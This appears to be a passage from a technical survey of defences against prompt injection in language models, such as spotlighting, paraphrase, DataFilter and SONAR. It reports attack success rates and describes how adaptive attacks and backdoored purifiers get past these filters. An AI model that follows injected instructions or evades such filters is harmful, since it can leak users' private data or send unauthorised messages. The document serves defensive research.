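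An attacker can also tamper with a purifier without supplying the model. Li, Pang and colleagues describe an attack in which the defender fine-tunes a sound model on new data, some of which the attacker has altered to contain the trigger. Anyone who collects training pictures from the internet takes this risk. A hand-designed method that relies on data, such as quilting, which uses a database of patches, could in principle have a similar weakness.

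Someone could tamper with a JPEG program too, but an engineer can run an independently written program with the same quantisation table and compare the outputs. This check doesn't work for a diffusion purifier, because any program that loads the tampered parameters will reproduce the tampered behaviour. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but it can't show whether the publisher trained the model honestly.

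## Fixed marking and learned filtering of text prompts

The results for images only partly carry over to language models that process emails, web pages and other text from strangers. Trained filters stop ready-made attacks much better than simple fixed marks do, but the strongest adaptive attack gets past both most of the time.

In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that a language model will process for someone else. The model may then follow that instruction instead of the user's request, for example by sending private data to the attacker. Microsoft (2025) lists prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

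### Why text has no small perturbation budget

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a clean picture only slightly, so a purifier can try to recover something close to the original. Text has no comparable limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker who sends an email writes all of it. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. This rate depends heavily on which attacks they try.

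A defence also cannot delete every instruction, because ordinary emails often contain requests. If a user asks for a list of the tasks in a message, the model needs those requests to answer. Whether an instruction belongs in the text depends on what the user wants, whereas DiffPure can remove noise from a photograph without any information about the classifier's purpose.

### One sentence under six defences

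The table shows what the model would receive if the untrusted text were "Lunch is at noon."

| Defence | Kind | Text after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Fixed | `<<Lunch is at noon.>>` |
| Marking every word | Fixed | `Lunch^is^at^noon.` |
| Base64 encoding | Fixed | `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=` |
| Retokenisation | Fixed | `Lun/ch is at no/on.` |
| Paraphrase by a model | Learned | `We eat lunch at twelve.` |
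| Trained filter | Learned | `Lunch is at noon.` |

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Retokenisation splits words into smaller tokens than usual, shown here by slashes, without changing the letters. This sentence contains no instruction to remove, so the trained filter returns it unchanged.

### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) groups the first three defences under the name spotlighting. In each, the developer also tells the model how to recognise the untrusted text and not to follow any instructions in it. Spotlighting only labels the text, whereas JPEG compression and other image defences remove information from the input.

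They tested it on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple injected request. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with no defence and about half as often with delimiters. Marking every word cut the rate to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. For answering questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with marking and 1.8% with encoding.

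Marking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them considerably because the model made mistakes decoding the text, though the more capable GPT-4 performed well on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time.

They advised against delimiters, since an attacker who learns them can imitate them. For marking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker's chance of guessing it is

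$$\frac{1}{N^k}.$$

If the marker has five characters from a set of 30, the chance of guessing it is one in 24.3 million. But an attacker may not need to guess the marker, because the injected words still reach the model. Marking protects the user only if the model follows the developer's instruction to ignore those words.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones and voices on the same line. The tones and voices used different frequencies to prevent accidental interference, but callers could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel, but ordinary language models have no such channel.

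### Spotlighting against people and adaptive attacks

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The contest's version of spotlighting combined random delimiters with random marks between words. Participants knew how the defence worked, but not the exact marks.

The table covers a task in which the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each percentage is the share of teams attempting the task who eventually succeeded.

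| Defence | Teams that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Text classifier that looks for injections | 60.0 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9 |
| Detector that monitors the model's internal values | 44.0 |
| Language model acting as a judge | 31.8 |
| All of these together | 16.6 |

Teams could try as often as they liked, so these figures apply to persistent attackers. Fewer than 1% of all submissions in the contest's main phase succeeded. Every version of the assistant had some defence, so the contest did not measure how much spotlighting lowered the success rate.

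With the smaller model Phi-3 and longer inputs, almost no attack got past spotlighting. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 could not process the marked text properly. If so, spotlighting stopped these attacks much as an image transformation would by making the picture unrecognisable.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested marking and paraphrase on Google's Gemini 2.0. Both were only marginally successful, even against attacks prepared on the undefended model. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, worked much better but could also block legitimate requests.

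Shi and colleagues then adapted three attacks to each of eight defences. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations. The original did better in the other eight, a result they compare to gradient masking.

Despite these results, spotlighting is cheap and easy to add, and Microsoft offers it to developers as part of its Prompt Shields product.

### Retokenisation and paraphrase

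An early paper, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), examined retokenisation and paraphrase, which aim to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. Some attacks use strings of odd tokens found by computer search, and a small change can make the string useless. An instruction in plain language is harder to disrupt because it means the same however its words are split.

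In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these defences on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, using a hand-written attack. The two tasks were sorting news articles by topic and answering questions about a paragraph. Scores without an attack are out of 100, and attack success is a percentage.

| Defence | News, score without attack | News, attack success | Questions, score without attack | Questions, attack success |
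|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 64 | 68 | 85 |
| Delimiters | 78 | 54 | 74 | 64 |
| Retokenisation | 29 | 60 | 59 | 81 |
| Paraphrase | 22 | 37 | 35 | 3 |

Retokenisation barely slowed the attack, and it lowered the scores on ordinary text. Paraphrasing nearly stopped the attack on the second task but halved the model's score on clean paragraphs, perhaps because the answers depended on wording that the paraphrase changed.

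A low attack success rate can also hide a problem with paraphrasing. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, found that in 82.7% of cases the paraphrasing model carried out the injected instruction itself. The main model then never received the instruction, so the test counted the attack as stopped. This may do little harm if the paraphrasing model cannot send messages or use other tools, but the model has still not cleaned the text as the defender intended.

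### DataFilter

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a language model specifically to delete injected instructions. Their filter, a modified Llama-3.1-8B, receives the user's request u and the untrusted text x, and writes out a cleaned copy for the main model. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x\right),$$

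where x_clean is the text without the injection and θ stands for the filter's parameters. The loss is low when the filter gives a high probability to the correct cleaned text.

The training data come from about 19,000 public examples, each with a request and some text to work on. Each example appears once unaltered, so the filter learns to copy harmless text. It appears three more times with an instruction from another example inserted at the start, at the end or somewhere in between.

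Early versions of the filter sometimes deleted an injection and then generated a false continuation of the text, much as a diffusion purifier adds false detail. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore truncated some training texts, which taught the filter to stop where the real text stopped. When a tool returns structured data, the system filters each field separately so that the format stays valid.

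The filter needs the user's request as an input. A version trained without it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools such as email. But it did so by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless text that the agent needed.

The next table gives results for the full filter on AgentDojo, in per cent. PromptArmor uses another language model to find injected text and then deletes it. The last column comes from a separate test in which a strong language model with knowledge of the defence searched for attacks.

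| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Success of the best of four ready-made attacks | Success of the model-driven adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 42.5 | 100 |
| Delimiters | 77.3 | 32.1 | 99 |
| Repeating the user's request | 82.5 | 21.8 | 95 |
| PromptArmor | 72.2 | 2.5 | 93 |
| DataFilter | 79.4 | 1.2 | 83 |

DataFilter gave the best protection in both tests and lowered the task completion rate by only two points. But the comparison with fixed defences is incomplete, because Wang, Chen and colleagues tested delimiters, the form of spotlighting that Hines and colleagues advised against, but not word marking or encoding.

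Wang, Chen and colleagues first tried handwritten adaptive attacks aimed at the filter itself, which succeeded at most 1.0% of the time. The model-driven attack succeeded 83% of the time, so the first test established little, since an attacker can keep searching after the defender has settled on a filter. They call the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

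The model-driven attack came from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who had used adaptive attacks to defeat several kinds of existing defence. *PISmith* (2026) also found that leading defences against prompt injection remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

DataFilter also did worse in another group's test. On BIPIA, a set of tasks involving emails, code and other documents, Datta and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 23.1% with DataFilter and 43.5% without a defence. They counted an attack as successful if it had any influence on the answer, a stricter standard than in the original tests. They were comparing DataFilter with their own defence.

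### Where each kind can fail

When a language model is used to filter prompts, an attacker's text can change the filter's task. The filter must process the text to clean it, and it has the same difficulty separating instructions from data as the model it protects. The paraphrasing models that carried out injected instructions are an example. A photograph can make an image purifier remove too little or redraw the wrong thing, but it ordinarily cannot change the purifier's task.

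Marking does not have this weakness, because a program that replaces spaces with a symbol does the same thing whatever the text says. But it leaves the injected instruction in place, so the defence works only if the main model ignores that instruction.

Newer models are better at this, but not reliable. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest without adapting them, 58.0% succeeded on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5.

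Marking and filtering fail in different ways, so a defender might gain from using both. The contest offers some support for combining defences. All the defences together held teams to a 16.6% success rate, about half the rate for the best single defence. In a second phase with improved defences, no submission got past the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. That combination included spotlighting and several detectors, but no filter that deletes text.

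### A filter that cannot follow instructions

Datta and colleagues tried to avoid the weakness of learned filters by using a model that writes no text. Their defence, SONAR, uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. An attacker may fool this model but cannot make it carry out a task, because it outputs only probabilities.

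SONAR splits the untrusted text into sentences and compares each sentence S_i with the user's request I. It computes

$$a_i = p_{\text{support}}(I, S_i) - p_{\text{contradict}}(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_{\text{contradict}}(S_i, I).$$

A harmless fact in a document usually neither supports nor contradicts a request to summarise it, so both numbers are near zero. An injected instruction that conflicts with the request should have a low a_i and a high c_i. SONAR measures how unusual each value is within the document and adds the results:

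$$q_i = Z(c_i) + Z(-a_i).$$

Here Z is the number of standard deviations above the document's average. SONAR flags a sentence if q_i is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average q value, or if a separate check identifies the sentence as a command. It then deletes the flagged sentences and any neighbours that also conflict with the request or are closely related to a flagged sentence.

On BIPIA, SONAR cut the average attack success rate to 4.8%, compared with 23.1% for DataFilter. It was weakest on code, which does not divide neatly into sentences, and 15.0% of attacks on code still succeeded. On short texts, SONAR took about 0.04 seconds, while DataFilter took about 0.6 seconds.

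SONAR lowers performance on clean text by about four points on average, partly because it deletes the most suspicious sentence even when none stands out, unless that would leave no text. Losing one sentence may hardly affect a summary, but it could remove the fact that a user is asking about.

In Datta and colleagues' own adaptive tests, attacks succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. However, in their gradient-based attack, they tried to lower only the contradiction score c_i. They did not target a_i or the command check, both of which can also flag a sentence. An attack on all three signals would be a much better test.
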